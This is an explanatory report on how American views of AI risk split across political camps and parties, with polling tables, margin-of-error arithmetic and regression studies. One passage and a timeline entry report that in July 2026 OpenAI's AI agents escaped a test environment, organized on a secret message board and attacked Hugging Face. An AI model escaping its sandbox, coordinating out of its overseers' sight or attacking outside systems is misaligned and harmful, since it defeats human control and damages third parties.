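# How Views on AI Risk Divide by Party and Ideology

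## Which political camps argue about AI risk, and over what?

"AI risk" refers loosely to the harms people expect from artificial intelligence. The gravest is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. Politicians and voters also use the phrase for lost jobs, biased software, chatbots that hurt children, political censorship, data centers' strain on power and water supplies, and the prospect that China builds the best systems first. AI became an ordinary political subject only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and worries about it do not divide neatly between left and right. In the United States, each major party includes people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to slow it.

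### The worries

People who fear an AI catastrophe differ on what would cause it. Some worry about misuse. Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, quotes former California governor Jerry Brown, who sees a terrorist using AI to engineer a deadly pathogen as the most consequential danger. Others expect AI systems to act against their makers' wishes. Researchers use the term "alignment" for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

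In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* lists the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those three firms are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so some of the people who warn of extinction also lead the development of the technology.

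In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had organized on a secret message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Public concern grew over the year amid a series of AI-enabled hacks and a backlash against data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

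The other worries concern smaller or more immediate harms. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that AI is blocking young people from the administrative and lower-level technical jobs where they would learn a profession. Civil-rights researchers point to work from 2016 that found racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools. Several families have sued Character.AI, saying its chatbot contributed to their teenagers' suicides. Opponents of regulation fear that governments will use AI rules for Orwellian control, and many conservatives specifically fear censorship.

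Gage observes in *The AI Factions* that "safety" means extinction risk to one group, bias and discrimination to another, and child protection to Trump's populist base. Technology investors, Gage adds, see the term as a cover for regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to keep small rivals out. Two politicians can therefore both promise "AI safety" while supporting entirely different bills.

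Two people who both tell a pollster that AI worries them can want opposite laws, and each would consider the other's dangerous. One might fear that China will build the most powerful systems first, and want Congress to override state rules and speed up construction. The other might fear that nobody will be able to control those systems, whoever builds them, and want the government to be able to stop a developer.

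Groups that share a fear can still disagree about policy. Gage reports that among groups campaigning for children's safety, Fairplay and Encode want companies to check users' ages, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology oppose that as an identity checkpoint on the internet. A policy can also address one fear but not another. A county that bans data centers protects its own water and power supply, but a company can still train the same model elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centers in Malaysia. Cato opposes a national ban and has reason to stress such cases, but a local ban still does little for someone whose only fear is losing control of AI.

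### The camps

Schneier's early account, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, described three camps: people concerned about far-future dangers, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing, and people motivated by revenue or national security. Newer accounts have more camps and differ on how to divide them. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* groups populists and religious conservatives together as "Skeptics". The Daily Signal separates them because populists start with jobs and factories, while the pro-family groups start with human dignity. The finer division is more useful here and gives eight camps.

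The tech right consists of technology investors and executives who joined the Republican coalition around 2024 and favor acceleration, the policy of speeding up AI development and removing rules that slow it. They fear delay most, because it postpones cures and may let China take the lead. Their opponents usually mention Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar".

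The populist right distrusts large technology companies and puts workers, families and local control first. Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity. The American Conservative calls this camp's proposals vague, especially on jobs, where it says a serious remedy would embarrass most Republicans.

Religious conservatives often vote with the populists but start from the question of what a human being is. Daniel Cochrane, then at the Heritage Foundation, told The Daily Signal that people who see humans as body and soul will have a different idea of flourishing from people who think human nature is programmable. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants a federal working group on technology and the family. Many in this camp welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the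 dangers of AI.

Free-market libertarians worry more about government regulation of AI than about AI itself. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, Saunders places scholars such as Adam Thierer and Tyler Cowen outside both parties because they are not Trump Republicans. Libertarian principles do not always favor the AI industry, since the Cato Institute, for example, holds that local communities should decide whether to accept or refuse data centers.

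National-security hawks, who are found in both parties, judge AI policy mainly by its effect on rivalry with China. They disagree most clearly with the tech right over chips. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favor selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while analysts at the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute want to withhold them. Justen doubts that the hawks are a camp, because nearly everyone in Washington uses "beat China" to promote whatever policy they already preferred. He has a point about the slogan, but the chip dispute is real and divides the Republican coalition.

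Organized labor fears that AI will take workers' jobs, and its best-known ally is Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Gage reports that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, that the actors' and writers' unions are fighting for consent and pay when companies train models on their members' work, and that the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, has not united the unions behind a single position.

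Civil-rights and anti-monopoly progressives are both suspicious of large technology companies. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini developed the argument about bias. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts attack the companies' size and market power. Saunders warns against grouping Khan with Bernie Sanders, because an antitrust lawyer and a labor politician would use different remedies even when they blame the same companies.

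AI safety advocates are concerned above all with catastrophic risks. They want binding rules for frontier developers, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate among them over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. The first side considers Anthropic, whose founders reportedly left OpenAI over safety, hypocritical, while the second considers it the best hope. Justen, who works at a journalism center supported by a major funder of safety work, says that safety advocates generally like technology, while many left-wing critics despise AI products.

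| Camp | Main fear | Preferred remedy | Best-known figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Delay; losing to China; rules that favor incumbents | One light federal standard in place of state laws | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
| Populist right | Lost jobs; the power of large technology companies | State laws; limits on data centers | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Ron DeSantis |
| Religious conservatives | Harm to children, family life and human dignity | Limits on minors' use of chatbots; a voice for families and believers in policy | Michael Toscano, Daniel Cochrane |
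| Free-market libertarians | Government control of technology and speech | Markets and local choice | Adam Thierer, Tyler Cowen |
| National-security hawks | Chinese advantage built on American technology | Export controls on chips | Josh Hawley; analysts at the American Enterprise and Hudson institutes |
| Labor | Displacement; use of members' work without pay | Job protection; consent and pay for training data | Bernie Sanders (as ally); the auto, service, actors' and writers' unions |
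| Civil-rights and anti-monopoly progressives | Bias, surveillance, concentrated corporate power | Anti-discrimination rules; antitrust enforcement | Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Lina Khan, Elizabeth Warren |
| AI safety advocates | Mass death or loss of human control | Binding rules and testing for frontier developers; for some, a halt | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks |

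Hawley appears twice because people move between camps. Most politicians belong to none of them. The American Conservative places the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a pro-business middle that usually sides with the tech right and makes small concessions. Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI products for children, told The Daily Signal that populists, pro-family groups and security hawks make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. His figure is an advocate's guess, but it could still be compatible with the magazine's account, because he was describing voters and the magazine was describing officeholders.

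Democrats also have a pro-technology wing, which Saunders describes as a minority. He includes in it Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote his state's law on frontier AI developers. By Gage's count, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates) tied to the tech right spent $8.2 million against Bores in his 2026 congressional primary, evidently because of his support for such rules. His case shows the limits of sorting everybody into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI", since he can like the technology and still want rules against its worst outcomes.

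Leicht argues in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that the right has the harder task, because small government, distrust of technology companies, American jobs and strategic supremacy call for different policies, while the left has not yet faced a question it could not answer. That seems too generous to the left. The building trades are one counterexample, and New York is another. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, ordered a one-year pause on data centers while Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, campaigned for a longer one. Axios also found activists with Tea Party ties protesting against data centers that the White House wants, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus looking for libertarian Republicans to work with on surveillance.

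### Five terms from political science and law

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells its supporters what position to take. Trump gave one when he posted that data centers produced "LIQUID GOLD" and that Democrats must not be allowed to lose AI to China. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia gave Democrats a different one in his 2026 victory speech, when he said that the AI Silicon Valley is creating "risks human extinction" (quoted in McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*).

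Partisan sorting occurs when people's views on an issue come to match their party. Suppose half of each party's voters fear an AI catastrophe. If the fearful Republicans and the unworried Democrats swap parties, sorting is complete, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Issue polarization is a widening distance between the parties' positions. It can continue after sorting is complete, for example if one party moves from requiring safety reports to banning the training of new models while the other moves from light rules to none.

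Political scientists disagree about what starts partisan sorting. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that in racial politics, leaders took positions and voters followed. Saunders and his co-author Alan Abramowitz have long argued that voters drove much of the sorting, as those with settled commitments moved to the party that matched them once its leaders had made the choice clear. If leaders drive sorting, a few years of cues could make views on catastrophic AI risk a mark of party identity. If voters do, their older views about technology, jobs and regulation will matter more than who holds the White House. Saunders is defending his own side of a long dispute here, and he grants that his map of the AI camps describes policy elites and donors, not the electorate.

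Walters reports that Democrats spent more than $100 million in 2026 on ads that cast Republicans as too accommodating to AI companies. With these ads, Democrats sought issue ownership, which is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, but "floor" preemption leaves stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the proposed FRONTIER Act that would override only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, including stricter ones, for a period of years.

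### Timeline, 2022 to November 2026

- **October 2022:** The Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Justen traces to the civil-rights researchers' work on bias.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
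- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk.
- **2024:** Andreessen, a former Democrat, gave millions to Trump's presidential campaign.
- **February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI summit in Paris. Saunders calls the speech explicitly accelerationist; UnHerd heard a politician trying to please technology donors and worried workers at once.
- **July 2025:** The Senate struck down the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and the White House issued an AI Action Plan built around faster innovation.
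- **December 11, 2025:** Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, credit the order with clarifying where each faction stood.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **Summer 2026:** New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers.
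- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats won both chambers of Congress, in an election that AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* explains chiefly by anger over prices, the Iran war and corruption.

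## How far apart are Republican and Democratic voters on AI risk?

Most voters in both parties think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it more. Democrats are more likely to hold these views, usually by 15 to 25 percentage points, though the gap ranges from almost zero to 30 points depending on the question. This gap is recent, and Republicans were more worried than Democrats until at least 2023.

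### Polls from autumn 2026

In an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% of all adults gave that answer, while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, though this is easy to endorse because agreeing doesn't require giving anything up.

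ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, and 33% saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The share was 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%), and majorities of each party did so in both cases.

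Reuters/Ipsos found in October that 62% of voters feared for humankind's future, and that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported nearly the same split among 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, where 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more rather than let companies regulate themselves. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) reports that Trump had already come out against any regulation in mid-September, so most Republicans in these polls disagreed with their party's leader.

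The gap shrinks when questions use milder wording. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found Republicans and Democrats one point apart in the share who considered AI at least "somewhat" risky for society. That answer can include both people who worry about students cheating and people who expect AI to kill everybody. YouGov (2026), polling from May 29 to June 1, found a gap of only five points on whether AI was advancing too quickly.

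| View | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June) | YouGov | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | The Pulse of NH | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |
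| Regulation should be stricter | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The widest gap is on inequality, which the parties argued about long before ChatGPT. The gap on extinction is in the middle of the table in percentage points, but it looks more partisan as a ratio, since Democrats are about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of it.

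### Could chance explain the AP-NORC gap?

A poll's published margin of error applies to the whole sample. The margin for the difference between Republicans and Democrats is larger, because each party's figure comes from fewer respondents and both figures can be off.

The calculation depends on how many Democrats and Republicans were interviewed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 people, including 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans. The same proportions in AP-NORC's sample would give about 1,050 Democrats and 820 Republicans.

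The margin of error must also account for weighting. AP-NORC (2026) weights its respondents to match census figures and the 2024 presidential vote, which makes the sample more representative but its estimates less precise. In an earlier poll of 1,289 people, AP-NORC (2025) reported a margin of ±3.8 points, compared with ±2.73 for a simple random sample of the same size. Squaring the ratio of these margins gives a design effect of about 1.94, which means the survey's design nearly doubled the variance of its estimates.

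If the September poll had a similar design effect, the standard error of the party gap is

$$\sqrt{1.94\left(\frac{0.76\times0.24}{1050}+\frac{0.54\times0.46}{820}\right)}\approx0.030$$

or three points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±6, so the gap of 22 points probably lies between 16 and 28. The exact group sizes matter little here. With only 600 people from each party, the margin would still be about ±7.

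Sampling error in AP-NORC's poll therefore cannot explain the difference between its 22-point gap between the parties and YouGov's five-point gap. Opinion may have polarized over the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Trump and Sanders took opposite sides on slowing AI down. But the polls also used different methods. YouGov selects respondents from people who volunteer for its panel, while AP-NORC recruits by random sampling, and the two questions were not identical. Tracing a change in opinion requires one pollster to ask the same question repeatedly.

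### Republicans used to be the more worried party

Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, based on a survey of 5,023 adults. Each group includes independents who lean toward that party.

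The Democratic figure changed most, rising from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican figure fell nine points after 2023. The partisan shifts since 2023 don't show in the national figure, which was 52% both that year and in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

The Pew question is about daily life, and someone can dislike AI in customer service without expecting a catastrophe. But the responses do show that Democrats have not always been the more worried party, and that a party's level of concern can change a lot in two to four years.

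The parties have also switched positions on confidence in regulation. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, those shares were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The presidency had passed from Biden to Trump in between, and the simplest explanation is that many people's answers partly reflected their views of the president. A related Pew question from March 2025 is consistent with this. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, but only 36% trusted their own country.

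Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI in January 2026, almost the same share as in 2023. If Pew is right about the parties, the share held steady because confidence rose in one party and fell in the other, reversing which party was more confident.

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their opinions of AI companies, which a change of president explains less directly. In 2024, Pew found that about six in ten people on each side had little confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Two years later, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats felt that way. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split in the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations. The parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but Republicans have since come to view them more favorably. The companies' leaders had drawn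 closer to Trump over that period, though neither survey can establish that this caused the split.

### Slowing down when it costs something

Republican and Democratic voters agree less when pollsters mention a drawback of caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

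The Politico result seems to contradict one from December 2025. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters wanted a careful approach to manage AI's risks, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions mentioned foreign rivals, but Fox did not tell people that being careful might mean losing to them. Someone who wants both careful development and an American lead could therefore choose caution in Fox's poll but not in Politico's. The polls were nine months apart, with many hacks in between, but the wording probably explains more of the difference.

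Republicans care more than Democrats about the AI race with China, but not because they think China is winning. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 30% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats considered China more advanced in AI, while 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats put the United States ahead. The rest saw a tie or were not sure.

Wording changes beliefs about extinction just as much. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June and found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. That is less than half the 63% in Politico's poll who saw "a real possibility" of extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the odds at one in ten could see a real possibility of extinction without thinking it likely.

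A poll's sponsor is another reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 call for a pause, published a poll in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The phrase "until safety is proven" makes the pause sound temporary and the alternative reckless. However, Fox News, which has no stake in a pause, found even more support for going carefully. The sponsor's wording seems to matter more than who the sponsor is, but these polls cannot separate the two effects because each asked a different question.

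Offering a "not sure" answer seems to have little effect on the share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered that answer in February, and 16% chose it, but 63% still chose "too quickly", nearly the same as the 64% AP-NORC found seven months later. Most of the unsure respondents seem to be people who would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slow".

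### The November exit polls

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports NBC's exit poll figures from November 2026. In their choice for Congress, 23% of voters called data centers a "crucial" factor and another 33% called them a "major" one, while 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community. CNN published the same percentages but described the topic more broadly than data centers, so its readers could mistake them for views on AI in general.

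Small differences between exit-poll reports are normal. Edwards-Levy (2025) explains in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that pollsters later weight their interviews to the election results, so a figure published on election night can change within days.

Most Americans did not vote on data centers, even though the 23% and 33% add up to 56%. Voters could call as many issues "major" as they liked, and 90% did so for corruption. Far fewer people pick AI or data centers when polls make them choose. In the July 2026 voter survey published by Puck (2026), 17% named political corruption as the country's biggest issue and 2% named artificial intelligence. Infobae reports that fewer than 1% of voters told The New York Times and Siena University in September that AI or data centers would decide their vote.

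Fear of extinction does not by itself make AI a voting issue. In Jain's poll, 27% of respondents thought extinction likely, but nearly all of them (25% of the whole sample) left AI out of their top two issues.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers voted Democratic. But opponents were three-quarters of the electorate, and any group that large will probably lean toward whichever party wins. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) provides a better test, using an August poll of 1,000 adults. It finds that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that opposition to data centers led people to favor Democrats, though people may also have turned against data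 centers because they already disliked Trump, who promoted them.

### Opposing a data center is not the same as fearing AI

The 76% figure doesn't measure how many people fear an AI catastrophe. When The Conversation's researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other damage to their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, and even that group included people who simply wanted better regulation.

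In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 72% of adults opposed a new data center in their community and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk also opposed a data center, they would make up fewer than half of the opponents. This rough upper limit is also below half within each party, at 24 of every 58 Republican opponents and 40 of every 81 Democratic opponents.

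Views on AI and on data centers are still related. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expect it to help society were more open to them. In the Times/Siena poll, Democratic opponents of data centers cited the environment almost twice as often as Republican opponents, who were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general. More Democrats oppose data centers, but a larger share of Republican opponents may be objecting to AI itself.

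Republicans in particular are more likely to oppose data centers in their own communities than in the country generally. When Times/Siena asked 1,503 likely voters about building data centers anywhere in the country, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were opposed. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) notes that the pollsters sorted people by their 2024 vote, so the "Republican" figure covers Trump voters. In the polls that specified people's own communities, a majority of Republicans were also opposed.

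### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election, and many people chose neither when polls gave them that option. In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025), 64% of respondents in September 2025 saw no difference between the parties or were not sure. The Republican lead narrowed from seven points to about three when YouGov repeated the question late that year. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 97% of voters chose one party or the other in April 2026, with Democrats slightly ahead.

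| Poll | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2025 | YouGov | 15% | 22% | about 63% |
| YouGov, late 2025 | YouGov | 18% | 20% | about 62% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Fox News | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Times/Siena, September 2026 | Infobae | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | 26% | 19% | 55% |

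The Times/Siena result attracted attention because AI was the only issue in the poll on which Democrats did not lead. But Republicans led by only two points, and the sampling error on that difference is at least four and a half points. When pollsters push undecided people to choose, their answers mostly reflect party loyalty, which is probably why the Fox and Times/Siena figures are so close to even.

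The Democrats' seven-point lead in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll is too large to be due to chance, and the same pollsters had found the parties roughly tied in April. YouGov's change in 2025 was small but in the same direction. The Democrats were probably gaining trust on AI as the midterms approached, but from a low level. In the October poll, 49% trusted neither party. In AP-NORC's September poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten of each chose neither.

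## What besides party predicts how worried a person is about AI?

Party explains only part of how people feel about AI. Researchers have also compared people by age, gender, education, religion and trust, and by what they expect AI to do. Many of their surveys cover jobs or AI in general, and the traits that predict those worries may not predict fear of extinction.

### How to read a regression

Most of these studies use regression, which looks for the weighted sum of people's characteristics that best fits their answers. A simple model of worry might be

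$$\text{worry}_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{party}_i+\beta_2\,\text{ideology}_i+\beta_3\,\text{trust}_i+\beta_4\,\text{knowledge}_i+\beta_5\,\text{age}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $i$ is a respondent and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Each coefficient $\beta$ is the expected difference in worry between two people who differ by one unit on that characteristic and match on all the others. The party coefficient therefore compares a Democrat with a Republican who has the same ideology, trust, knowledge and age.

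Few such pairs exist, because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans. If the other predictors account for 75% of the variation in party, the variance of the party coefficient is $1/(1-0.75)=4$ times what it would be without overlap, and its margin of error doubles. The estimate could then be too imprecise to detect a real difference between the parties.

When predictors overlap, controlling for one can also hide the effect of another. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans consider AI a serious risk, this belief adds one point to support for regulation in either party, and the parties don't otherwise differ. Democrats will average 0.2 points higher. But if a regression includes perceived risk, the party coefficient falls to zero, because Democrats and Republicans who share a view of the risk support regulation equally. Party could still affect support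 for regulation, since it may be the reason more Democrats are worried.

### Perceived risk and left-right ideology

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 5.28. Their regression gives these differences, each with the other characteristics held constant:

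| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| High rather than low education | +0.66 | Yes |
| Sees AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63 | Yes |
| High rather than low income | +0.62 | Yes |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18–34 | +0.60 | Yes |
| High rather than low knowledge of AI | +0.26 | Yes |
| High rather than low trust in government | +0.12 | No |
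| Left rather than center | +0.09 | No |
| Right rather than center | −0.04 | No |
| Woman rather than man | +0.01 | No |

Left and right differ by only 0.13 points on whether AI needs regulating. The gap between people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity is almost five times as large. However, perceived risk predicts these views no better than education, income or age. It is also a weaker predictor than it looks because the two questions partly measure the same attitude, and someone who has just called AI a risk to society will find it natural to agree that it needs regulating.

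Support for regulation is not a reliable measure of fear of AI. Respondents who placed AI midway between risk and opportunity supported regulation about 0.2 points less than those who saw it as an opportunity. Some optimists may want rules that help the technology succeed, and many people at the midpoint may have no strong views.

Ideology's small coefficient could reflect the problem in the party example, since the model holds perceived risk constant. An experiment in the same survey avoids that problem by comparing people on the left and right without holding perceived risk constant. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of invented proposals, which varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a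 proposal if it aimed at safety. Those on the left and right made similar choices, even on whether governments or firms should write the rules.

These results are compatible with the American party gap over stricter regulation. The study measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and it combined data from seven countries. A populist conservative who wants the government to protect workers could count as left or center on such a scale. The study is good evidence that economic ideology has not divided opinion about AI across these countries, but it is weak evidence about American partisanship.

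### Beliefs about winners and losers

One way to explain perceived risk is to ask people whom they expect AI to hurt. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect workers, companies and consumers. The study has since appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, according to Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026).

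The researchers used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population contains several hidden groups with different patterns of answers. If group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, the probability of a particular set of answers $y_1,\dots,y_J$ is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_j\mid k)$$

The researchers choose the number of groups, and the method finds the group sizes and answer patterns that best fit the data. It does not sort people by age or party, so the researchers can test afterwards whether the groups differ politically.

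*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) divides people into four groups by what they expect from AI. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know. Substituters are significantly more likely to support heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. More generally, people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses over those that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

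Two people can therefore be equally sure that AI will change the economy but want very different things from the government. The immigration result is odder, since limiting immigration doesn't stop a company from replacing its staff with software. It fits an earlier argument in *Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2021) that people who lose out economically tend to blame immigrants and foreign workers and discount the effects of technology.

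Borwein and colleagues also found that these beliefs divided voters along existing party lines. But YouGov collected the answers in November 2023, before Democrats became as concerned about AI in general as Republicans were, so the link between party and these beliefs may have changed too.

The same survey produced two more journal articles. One of them, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, examines whether AI could provoke the kind of backlash that globalization did. Because these articles share respondents, they cannot replicate one another. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* provides better evidence that people hold distinct theories of AI's effects. It applied the method to 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and found that the two groups differed systematically in their theories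 and in the policies they preferred.

### Personal characteristics and trust

Women worry more than men about several of AI's nearer-term effects. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about eight possible consequences of AI. Gender was the only demographic characteristic that consistently predicted concern. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, cites earlier findings that women are more anxious about job loss, unfairness and misuse. This is the best-replicated demographic difference covered here, but women and men in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey supported regulation almost equally.

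Older people tend to trust AI less, and in that seven-country survey they also tended to want more regulation. This may be partly because they use AI tools less and so are less familiar with them. *Will AI Take My Job?* suggests that the difference may come from digital skills and confidence rather than age itself.

Educated people and those who know more about AI seem to worry less about it but are more likely to want it regulated. Education usually goes with less anxiety about AI, and Palm and colleagues describe German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, educated and knowledgeable people were more likely to say that AI needs regulation. When respondents had to choose between safety and innovation, those with high education, high income and professional jobs favored safety less strongly than those with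 none of these, by about 8.5 percentage points.

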